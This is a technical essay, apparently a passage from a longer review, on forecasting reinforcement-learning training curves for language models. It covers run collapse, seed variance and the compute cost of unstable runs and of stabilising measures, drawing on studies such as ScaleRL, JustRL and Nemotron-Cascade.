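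Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on forecasting, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems with a verifiable reward, and held back another 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. They then fitted this curve:

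$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens.

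The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques, including truncated importance ratios and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. At its standard batch size, the fit gave $A = 0.61$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 2{,}542$. After 8,000 GPU-hours, $(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B = 0.318^{1.92} \approx 0.111$, so the run has made 1/1.111, or about 90%, of its gain. The last column below uses an illustrative starting pass rate of 0.30.

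| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 27% | 0.38 |
| 2,542 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 4,000 | 70% | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 90% | 0.58 |
| 16,000 | 97% | 0.60 |

In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with bigger batches, then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate stayed close to the forecast. A forecast for Llama-4 Scout, a larger Mixture-of-Experts model, also held when the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000-hour run.

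The predicted ceiling depended on the type of curve fitted. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, but a power law fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

To measure how much the ceiling varies by chance, the team trained ScaleRL three times. The fitted values of $A$ differed by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the team treats differences below about 0.02 as noise. When they removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, the ceilings all stayed within this margin, so they compared the variants by learning speed.

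### How difficult were these forecasts?

Doubling the compute is a less demanding test than it sounds, because ScaleRL's curve is already nearly flat by 8,000 GPU-hours. With a starting pass rate of 0.30, the next 8,000 hours add only 0.02 to the pass rate. A guess that the model would stop improving at 8,000 hours would have been off by about the error margin.

The same is true of the 100,000-hour run. Its fitted values were $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 10{,}909$, so it had made 93% of its predicted total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by the end. The forecast was still useful because it showed that another 50,000 hours would add less than two points. But it provides little evidence about whether a team could have forecast the ceiling from the first 5,000 hours.

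That would be much harder. When $C$ is far below $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R_C - R_0 \approx (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^B$$

so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks almost the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Suppose $B$ is 1.7 for two recipes. One will eventually gain 0.30 and has its midpoint at 10,000 hours, while the other will gain 0.60 and has its midpoint at about 15,000. After 2,000 hours, their gains are 0.018 and 0.019, a difference far too small to notice. After 100,000 hours, they are 0.29 and 0.58.

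Many teams never train long enough to see the curve bend. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most runs covered only the early part of the curve, so the researchers fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. They also found that a model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning closely followed its pretraining loss, a measure of how well the base model predicts text. The base model therefore helps predict a run's result before reinforcement learning begins.

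### Recipes that start slowly and finish ahead

If you compare two recipes by their scores after a short run, you can pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found this when they increased ScaleRL's batch size from 768 responses to 2,048. The larger batches raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours.

If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curves give 0.58 for the smaller batches and 0.43 for the larger ones after 8,000 hours. The larger batches catch up only at about 38,000 hours. Allowing longer responses similarly slowed early progress and raised the ceiling. The team also found that some published recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

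A fitted curve can predict such a reversal, but only if the slower run has gone far enough. At 8,000 hours, the run with larger batches has made only 37% of its gain, so its ceiling is still hard to estimate.

The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. In the team's early baseline, higher precision in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the higher precision still helped Scout. So adding up the gains from changes tested separately won't reliably predict their combined effect.

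### Does the forecast hold for other skills?

The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes forecasting easier. With smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the test problems kept rising, so no one could have predicted this from the pass rate.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on outside benchmarks, again after training with verifiable rewards. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

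The forecasts were reliable for maths but much less reliable for coding and planning, and individual benchmarks were less predictable than the average. A maths run can therefore continue as expected while its effect on other abilities differs from the forecast.

The team also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, plotting both against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps extremely well but gave different forecasts for later steps. The maths-only run kept improving and stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems flattened on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A close fit to the early steps therefore didn't show which forecast to trust.

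A forecast that works for twice the compute may fail badly for eight times as much. For example, a team could draw a straight line through the midpoint of ScaleRL's curve, matching the curve's slope there and assuming the same starting pass rate of 0.30. After one doubling of compute from the midpoint, the curve gives a pass rate of 0.55 and the line gives 0.56. After three doublings, the curve gives 0.60 and the line gives 0.76.

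### Runs that left the curve

All the successful forecasts come from runs without a serious failure. Khatri and colleagues' baseline, which resembled GRPO without a KL penalty, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Changing its clipping limit extended the stable period to about 5,000 GPU-hours, and higher precision extended it to about 6,000. CISPO, a loss function that caps large importance ratios without removing the tokens from the update, extended it to about 7,000. The team could train for 16,000 GPU-hours and check its forecasts properly only after combining the best choices.

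Instability often accompanied truncated responses, which reach the length limit before the model has finished. At a batch size of 768, training usually deteriorated once 10% to 15% of responses were truncated, and it didn't recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the truncated share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. On Scout, it stayed below 2%.

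Khatri and colleagues explain that truncation leaves fewer useful responses in each batch. If 15% of 768 responses hit the length limit, 653 remain, but losing those responses at random would increase the noise in the batch average by only about 8%, which seems too little to cause a collapse. Truncation may do more harm because it mostly removes long attempts at hard problems, or it may be a symptom of another fault that makes responses longer. The team didn't vary truncation on its own, so the results support using truncation as a warning sign more than as an explanation.

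GSPO, an algorithm that uses one importance ratio for a whole response instead of one per token, failed with less warning, several times breaking down suddenly in the middle of training. Going back to an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout, and the team found no bug. A curve fitted before such a failure would not have predicted it, because the S-shaped formula can only rise towards its ceiling.

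### How many runs does a fair comparison need?

Even if neither recipe collapses, the better one can score lower by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) gave an example before researchers commonly used these methods on language models. The researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups ($p = 0.0016$), although only the random seeds differed.

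The number of runs a team needs depends on the difference it wants to detect, $d$, and the standard deviation between seeds, $\sigma$. If the team trains each recipe $n$ times, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 times this size. To find a real difference 80% of the time, the team needs it to be another 0.84 times larger, or 2.80 times in all. Solving for $n$ gives

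$$n \approx 2\times 2.80^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

To detect a difference of 0.02, a team needs 4 runs per recipe if $\sigma$ is 0.01, 16 if it is 0.02, and about 98 if it is 0.05. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, even a difference of 0.05 takes 16 runs per recipe.

The formula is too optimistic for small numbers of runs because it assumes the team already knows $\sigma$. If the team has to estimate $\sigma$ from its own results, 4 runs per recipe would detect a difference of twice $\sigma$ only about 65% of the time, and the team would need 6 runs per recipe to pass 80%. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also warns that the error rates of such tests can be wrong when the results don't meet the tests' assumptions.

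### How much results vary in practice

In some settings, a few runs are enough to tell a real gain from noise. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on coding problems with three seeds. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a two-point gain would stand out clearly.

In others, even a large gain could be luck. Scores from the three runs in *Never Stop Thinking* had standard deviations of 5 and 6 points on two tests and 12 points on the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier. With a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a two-point gain would take more than 560 runs per recipe.

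The starting model can also change how much results vary across seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a vision-language model, each on a different dataset, then gave both the same 32 updates of GRPO. Over three seeds, one version averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other averaged 67.5% with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. A team therefore can't assume that the noise measured on one starting model applies to another.

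A small study may have enough runs to confirm one effect of a recipe but not another. *QLPO* (2026) tests a method for making reasoning shorter. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average response from 9,256 tokens to 6,753. By the formula, confirming a difference that large takes only three runs per recipe. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 69.0%, and confirming a gain that small would take about 36 runs per recipe. The paper used three seeds, so it rightly bases its claim on length.

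Researchers can also be too cautious. *SD-Search* (2026) compares methods for answering questions with a search engine. Over five seeds each, its method averaged 0.428 and an earlier one 0.404, both with a standard deviation of 0.008. The paper declines to call the gap statistically significant, but three standard deviations is strong evidence with that many runs. Caution is more justified for the individual benchmarks, some of which have few questions.

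Teams comparing two recipes can sometimes get by with fewer runs by using the same seeds for both. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did this with GRPO and a variant called VEPO on maths problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the three seeds. The standard deviation of these gaps was 0.17, whereas the spread within each set of runs implies about 0.76 if the two sets were unrelated. Perhaps a lucky order of training problems helped both recipes, so its effect cancelled out in the difference. Three pairs are too few to show how reliably this happens.

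The test also adds noise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of lessons from training with verifiable rewards, describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. If a model answers half of its questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on 36 questions and 2 on 500. But a bigger test can't remove the differences between training runs. In fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training the model again changed the results about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested, because the error bar covered only the choice of test questions.

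### Two seeds, one collapse

The formula assumes that results cluster around an average, with moderate differences on either side, which is not true when runs collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus if they were short. Wrong answers got no length penalty, which removed the cause of collapse described earlier. The two runs below differed only in their seed.

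| Step | Stable run: accuracy / tokens | Collapsed run: accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 |

At step 400, the run that later collapsed looked better than the other, since it had nearly the same accuracy and used 41% fewer tokens. A team that stopped both runs there and chose between them might well have kept the less stable one.

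Response length was a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret because the stable run's responses also fell below 2,778 tokens by step 1,000, when the run was still 87.8% accurate. The speed of the change may be a better signal. Between steps 200 and 400, responses shortened by 42% in the run that collapsed and by 9% in the stable run. Two runs are too few to establish what rate of shortening is dangerous.

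The paper traces the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in length just as it magnifies small errors in a reward model's scores. When all the answers in a group are correct and almost equally long, GRPO still pushes the policy strongly towards the shorter ones. Chance early in training may determine whether answers become too short for the model to reason properly.

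The average final accuracy of the two runs is 72%, which describes neither of them. When some runs collapse, a team needs to know both how often that happens and how well the recipe does when it doesn't. If 1 in 10 seeds collapses, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all finish without collapsing, and a team would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Long runs are usually too expensive to repeat that many times.

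The three repeats of ScaleRL agreed closely, which is good evidence about the ceiling of a run that doesn't collapse, but three successes alone can't rule out even a fairly high risk of collapse. The team's many other successful runs with variants of the recipe make a high risk much less likely, although those runs didn't all use the same settings.

### What exists for preference rewards

No well-known RLHF study has run a test like ScaleRL's 100,000-hour one, which fit a curve of quality against compute to part of a policy's training and checked it against the rest. The closest studies forecast something narrower or describe results after the fact.

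*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) shows that a reward model's error on unseen data falls along a regular curve as training compute grows. The curve fits the data with an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This helps a team decide how large a reward model to train, but it doesn't predict how good a policy trained with that model will be.

A more accurate judge can even produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. They then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO, which learns from comparisons between the current policy's own responses. In seven of eight matched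 settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak quality.

One policy in that study also shows why the S-shaped curve may not suit preference rewards. The researchers rated policies with Elo scores, as in chess. A policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. The policy from an untrained judge had a lower peak but was ahead by step 460, at 542. An S-shaped curve only rises, so it could not have forecast the fall or the change of order.

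These ratings came from a larger language model that matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, so they measure human opinion only indirectly. The paper also presents its scaling curves as descriptions of the data, not as tested forecasts.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compares policies of different sizes trained with the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF shrank from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion, so a prediction based on the smaller policy would have overestimated the larger one's gain. In the same study, PPO's reward rose more steadily than GRPO's, but the final policies performed about equally well.

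### Is stability the cause?

Khatri and colleagues conclude that stable recipes follow predictable curves. This is partly true by definition, because the S-shaped formula cannot represent a collapse, so a recipe that collapses must miss its forecast. They also left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, partly because less stable recipes often strayed from the curve in that period.

But leaving out the start doesn't explain the result for ScaleRL. When the team fitted the whole 100,000-hour run, the estimated ceiling was 0.655 instead of 0.645, well within the error margin. Smoothness also didn't guarantee that the three repeats would agree, since they could have levelled off at different scores. The Qwen team likewise found that stable runs from models with different starting data ended with similar scores.

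Other evidence shows that a smooth run can be hard to predict. In *PRIOR*, results varied between seeds by very different amounts for the two starting models. Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were unreliable for coding and planning, even though the maths scores behaved as expected. The usual internal measurements don't show how well a run will turn out either. ScaleRL's runs with small and large batches had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batches gave clearly better results on outside benchmarks.

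Stability and predictability may also share a cause. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in each update, which could both prevent a collapse and make repeated runs more alike. If so, stabilizing training in another way, such as by strengthening the KL penalty, might not make the results more predictable.

Researchers could separate these explanations by deciding in advance what counts as stable. For example, they could train 20 recipes for 8,000 GPU-hours and label a run stable if fewer than 5% of its responses hit the length limit. They would then forecast every run to 32,000 GPU-hours, including the unstable ones, and count each later collapse as a forecasting error. If the stable runs had smaller errors even after excluding the collapses, they would be easier to forecast for some reason beyond avoiding collapse. For RLHF, researchers would also need to forecast human ratings,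 because a curve fitted to the reward model's score could be accurate while the answers got worse.

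## How much compute do unstable runs waste, and what does stability cost?

When a run collapses, the team loses the compute it used after the last good checkpoint, and sometimes the whole run. It may then need more compute to restart, to run extra seeds to check whether the collapse was bad luck, and to search for safer settings. Engineers also spend time looking for the fault. The third claim for stable training is that it avoids this waste, but stabilising measures have their own drawbacks.

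### The expected cost of a run that can fail

Suppose a complete attempt costs $c$ and fails with probability $p$. A failed attempt ends after a fraction $f$ of its length, and the team starts again from the beginning until an attempt succeeds. On average, there are $p/(1-p)$ failures before the first success, and each one costs $fc$. The expected total is therefore

$$c\left(1+\frac{fp}{1-p}\right)$$

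If 30% of attempts fail and they fail halfway through, the expected compute is $1.21c$. If 60% fail, it is $1.75c$. Doubling the failure rate more than triples the waste, from $0.21c$ to $0.75c$, because the restarts can fail too. A team can also use much more compute than the average. With a 60% failure rate, there is a 13% chance that the first four attempts all fail, which brings the total to at least $3c$.

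The cost depends heavily on how soon the team notices a failure and how far back it has to go:

| What happens after a failure | Cost if 30% fail | Cost if 60% fail |
|---|---|---|
| The team notices only at the planned end | 1.43c | 2.50c |
| The team stops halfway and starts again | 1.21c | 1.75c |
| The team stops a quarter of the way and starts again | 1.11c | 1.38c |
| The team resumes from a checkpoint and loses 7.5% of a run | 1.03c | 1.11c |

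The last row fits a 1,000-step run in which the team saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and notices a collapse 50 steps after it begins. The last good checkpoint is saved, on average, 25 steps before the collapse begins, so each failure wastes about 75 steps.

Checkpoints don't always save this much. A fault may have entered the weights long before the scores fell, so the team may have to return to an earlier checkpoint than it expects. Some failures also recur, as GSPO's did on Llama-4 Scout even after repeated returns to a stable checkpoint. The formula models each failure as a chance event that might not happen again. If a recipe collapses every time, the team has to change it, because restarting only wastes more compute.

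Early warnings can also waste compute by stopping healthy runs. Suppose 30% of runs would collapse, and a warning catches all of them a quarter of the way through instead of halfway. If the warning also stops 10% of healthy runs, the expected compute is $1.15c$, compared with $1.21c$ without it. If it stops 25% of healthy runs, the expected compute rises to $1.23c$, and the team would use less by ignoring the warning. A warning based on response length could easily cause such false alarms, since responses can get shorter in healthy runs as well as in failing ones.

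*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) includes a small test of early detection in language models that train repeatedly on their own output. Each experiment was a chain of ten training rounds. When a controller detected a collapse, it could cut the next round to a ten-step trial. Over five seeds, chains with the controller used an average of 141 gradient steps, 14.5% fewer than the 165 used without it. Their final success rate was also slightly higher, at 13.8% compared with 11.8%. These runs were very short, and the gradient step counts exclude the compute used for sampling and testing.

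### What one collapse costs

Zheng and colleagues estimate that their maths experiments used 5 to 6 GPU-hours per gradient step. Each step trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,024 responses, so each response took about 20 seconds of GPU time. A run that collapses at step 1,000 with no usable checkpoint therefore wastes 5,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours, while losing only 75 steps wastes about 400.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At those prices, the 1,000-step collapse would cost roughly $7,500 to $18,000. Two weeks of debugging would add $12,000 if an engineer costs an employer $150 an hour, so staff time can cost as much as the lost compute.

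RLHF runs can use much less compute. In a benchmark of PPO with a reward model, *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) processed 1,024 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model in 471 seconds on 16 GPUs, or about 2.1 GPU-hours. A 70-billion-parameter model took 4,489 seconds on 32 GPUs, or about 40 GPU-hours. At those speeds, training on 80,000 prompts would take about 160 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 3,100 for the larger one.

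A collapse halfway through the smaller run would waste about 80 GPU-hours, or $120 to $240. An engineer's afternoon spent on the problem would cost more. For small RLHF models, stability therefore mostly saves people's time. Compute matters more for large models and for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

### Seeds and searches can cost more than collapses

Variation between seeds may waste more compute than restarts do. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a difference of 0.02 between two recipes takes 32 runs in total if the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, but 8 if it is 0.01. Halving the standard deviation therefore saves 24 runs, whereas removing a 60% risk of failure from one run saves three quarters of a run.

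Stabilising a recipe is much less certain to reduce the spread between seeds than to prevent collapse. Few teams would pay for 32 long runs to compare recipes, so most would probably accept a less reliable comparison and might then spend compute scaling up the worse recipe.

A training recipe that is sensitive to its settings also needs more tuning runs. Testing every combination of five values for three settings takes 125 runs, while testing two values for each takes 8. Khatri and colleagues found that the upper clipping limit in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changed the highest score the model could reach. Setting CISPO's limit to 4, 5 or 8 made no significant difference, so a team using CISPO can use its tuning runs for something else.

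Fixing one problem often causes another. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent trained with verifiable rewards on a small number of GPUs. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third, and raising the upper clipping limit was not enough to fix the fourth. The collapse came at step 30, so it wasted little compute by itself. Most of the wasted compute must have come from the repeated attempts to fix it.

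### When stabilising measures help, and when they don't

*Nemotron-Cascade* provides the most useful evidence on whether stabilising measures are worthwhile in RLHF itself. Its initial setup used GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a weak KL penalty, so even the run that was stable for only 350 steps already had one stabilising measure, the KL penalty.

The team then divided each response's contribution by its length, so that long responses no longer had more influence than short ones. This limited the growth in length and extended stable training to 550 steps.

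The team needed reward shaping to reach 950 steps. They normalised the rewards within each group, as GRPO does when it calculates advantages, and then applied tanh, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. In a group of eight, an outlier's normalised score can reach 2.65. Tanh cuts this to 0.99 but only reduces an ordinary score of 0.50 to 0.46, so the outlier's lead over the ordinary answer shrinks from 2.15 to 0.53.

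The table shows the best checkpoint from each run. ArenaHard is an earlier version of the open-ended test used for Rufus-Air. Style control adjusts ArenaHard scores for features such as length.

| Reward model and measures | Step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME 2025 maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B, plus equal weight per response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
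| 7B, plus reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B, all three measures | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72B, none of them | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

Extending training from 350 to 550 steps looks worthwhile, since every score in the table rose. The case for the last 400 steps is weaker, because they raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the score with style control by 0.8 and the maths score by 2.0. A run can stay stable long after useful learning has ended, and the extra steps use as much compute as any others. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

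With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the team scored slightly higher without the measures on five of six tests, including the three in the table. The largest gap was only 1.2 points, so the evidence that the measures did harm is weak, but this run clearly didn't need them.

The 72B rows start from a stronger language model, so their higher scores don't show the effect of the reward model. The team separately trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes. Responses kept getting longer with the smallest reward model, but their length was much steadier with the largest. The policy trained with the largest also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025. These results make it more likely that the difference in stability comes from the reward model and not just the choice of policy.

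So large an effect would have been hard to predict from RewardBench, the standard test of reward models. It checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and the 7B model scored 92.0 and the 72B model 95.2. PPO and GRPO exploit a reward model's errors, so a few percentage points of error can matter a great deal.

A larger reward model takes more compute to train and run, but it may still improve stability for relatively little compute. Nvidia's reward model reads only a reasoning model's final answer, while the policy generates up to 12,000 tokens, one at a time. Choosing prompts carefully takes even less compute. Nvidia found that prompts unlike the reward model's training prompts often caused instability or collapse, so it left them out.

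*JustRL* shows that a simple recipe can support a long training run when the reward comes from an answer checker. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps on 32 GPUs in about 15 days, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. They used no KL penalty or length penalty and kept the settings fixed throughout the run. The only special measure was a higher upper clipping limit. The same settings also worked on another model of the same size for 3,440 steps.

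*JustRL* reports that its model used half the compute of ProRL-V2, a nine-stage training recipe, and averaged 54.9% on nine maths tests, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2. The compute estimates are rough. They assume that every response reaches its maximum length, although the *JustRL* model's responses soon averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens out of a possible 16,000. They also assume that ProRL-V2 discards half of its prompts after sampling because the answers are all right or all wrong. Without this second assumption, the two compute budgets are about equal.

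*JustRL* tested two common improvements to its training method, and both made the results worse. A penalty for overlong responses lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient answer checker lowered it to 45%. In both runs, entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, less than half its usual level. Each experiment lasted at least 3,000 steps, so at the main run's speed the two together would have used about 16,000 GPU-hours, more than the main run itself. They still produced useful information, so a lab's unsuccessful experiments can't all be counted as waste.

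The paper acknowledges that it covers only maths and two small models, can't isolate why the recipe worked, and doesn't test whether longer runs need extra measures. It also suggests that these measures may help when rewards are noisier, as they usually are in RLHF. That fits Nvidia's results, where the measures helped with the weaker reward model. Adding them only when a run shows signs of trouble, as Nvidia's team recommends, seems sensible as long as going back to a checkpoint wastes little compute.

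### Trading speed for stability

Training on fresh samples for every update avoids policy staleness, but it leaves hardware idle because training can't start until the longest response in the batch is finished. If one processor generated a response of 4,500 tokens and then waited for another processor to finish one of 16,000, it would be busy only 28% of the time. Real systems lose less because each processor handles many responses at once.

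Suppose the longest response in each round of sampling takes 10 minutes to generate, and extra processors can't shorten that time. Eight updates on fresh samples need eight rounds, or 80 minutes. With eight times as many processors, a team could sample all the responses in one 10-minute round and split them into eight updates. But by the last update, the policy would have changed seven times since generating those responses.

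The Qwen team found that both approaches reached similar peak scores once training was stable, although reusing large batches required clipping and routing replay. In that case, accepting some staleness saves time without lowering the final score.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how stale the sampling program's weights can get before training collapses. They used GRPO, with no added correction for staleness, to train Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a verifiable reward. They gave the sampling program new weights only once every $S$ updates, and varied both $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$.

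The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$. If training is stable up to a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ when $S=4$, it will be stable up to only about $0.5 \times 10^{-6}$ when $S=16$. If progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, and both runs use their highest stable rate, the run with $S=16$ needs four times as many updates to get equally far. Synchronising less often would then have to make each update four times as fast for the two runs to take the same time. A team already using a low enough learning rate could increase $S$ without lowering the rate.

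Among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For example, if a run collapses after 200 updates at $\eta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, an unstable run at $\eta = 10^{-6}$ should collapse after about 800.

A lower learning rate can therefore waste more compute. If halving the rate still leaves it too high for stability, the run takes twice as many updates to collapse, but each update moves the policy about half as far, so the run fails at about the same distance from the start. A run that has improved for 700 updates at a lower rate may therefore be no more stable than one that failed at 200.

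Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of the feedback loop between stale samples and biased updates. Above a certain threshold, the policy keeps drifting in the same direction. The optimizer keeps its steps fairly constant in size for a given learning rate, so the policy drifts at a steady speed until it leaves the region where the GRPO formula is reliable. The real training runs support the timing better than this exact mechanism, and the 8-billion-parameter experiments tested the timing at only one value of $S$.

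The pattern suggests a way to choose settings that takes little compute. A team can run short tests at high learning rates, see roughly when they collapse, and use this to estimate how long a run at a lower rate must last before its survival is evidence of stability. The team still has to test the chosen settings over the full length of the run.

Khatri and colleagues show that sampling and training at the same time can be efficient if the lag between them stays small. Their system sends new weights to the sampling program after every update, even in the middle of a response, and pauses training if it gets too many updates ahead. This reduced idle time and reached a similar performance ceiling with much less compute than alternating between large batches of sampling and training. A limit of eight updates worked as well as four. The result is consistent with Song and colleagues' findings because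 the limit keeps the lag small and ScaleRL also caps large importance ratios.

Higher precision involves a similar tradeoff. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers often turn off software that makes repeated calculations agree exactly, because it is slower. Suppose a more precise setup slows every step by 20% but removes a 30% risk of collapse. If failures happen halfway through and the team restarts from the beginning, the slower setup uses slightly less compute than the faster one, $1.20c$ compared with an expected $1.21c$. If the team can resume from a checkpoint, the faster setup's expected compute is only $1.03c$, so preventing collapse alone doesn't justify the slower one. If the slower setup removes a 60% risk, it saves compute when the team would otherwise restart from the beginning, but still not when it can resume from a checkpoint.

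This calculation leaves out any improvement in the final model. Higher precision raised the maximum performance of Khatri and colleagues' early baseline, and that gain might have justified even a fairly large slowdown.

### Giving up some of the improvement

Other stabilising measures cost little compute but limit what the policy learns. If training fully maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, each response ends up with a probability proportional to

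$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 2 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the higher-reward answer's share rises from 50% to only 73%. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises to more than 99.99%. The stronger penalty prevents more than half of the possible gain if the rewards are right, but it protects the policy if the higher reward is a reward model error.

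*JustRL* argues that the KL penalty limits how far a model can improve, but doesn't test this by training a version with the penalty.

Choosing a sampling temperature involves a similar trade-off. A higher temperature makes the policy choose unlikely tokens more often. When Nvidia's team trained *Nemotron-Cascade* on coding problems with a verifiable reward, a temperature of 0.6 kept entropy steadier than 0.8 or 1.0 did but led to worse coding results. Higher temperatures let the policy discover more solutions but risked its entropy growing out of control.

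### Avoiding the loop with DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known way to avoid most of the costs of the RLHF loop. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. If the logarithms are 2 and −3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the quantity in the outer brackets is 0.5. The policy then gives the preferred response a 62% chance of winning. Training keeps widening the gap, but more weakly as this chance approaches 100%.

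DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so a bad update doesn't corrupt the next batch. It also has no importance ratios or value model. PPO usually needs four models in memory (the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model), while DPO needs only the policy and the starting model. Hu and colleagues list eleven measures that help keep PPO stable, most of which deal with parts that DPO doesn't have.

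DPO's largest saving comes from not generating new responses during training. In Hu and colleagues' initial profile of a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 80% of PPO's training time. With their faster software, generation still took 47% to 61%, depending on model size, and the updates took 29% to 40%. These figures give only a rough idea of the possible saving, because each DPO example contains two responses to train on.

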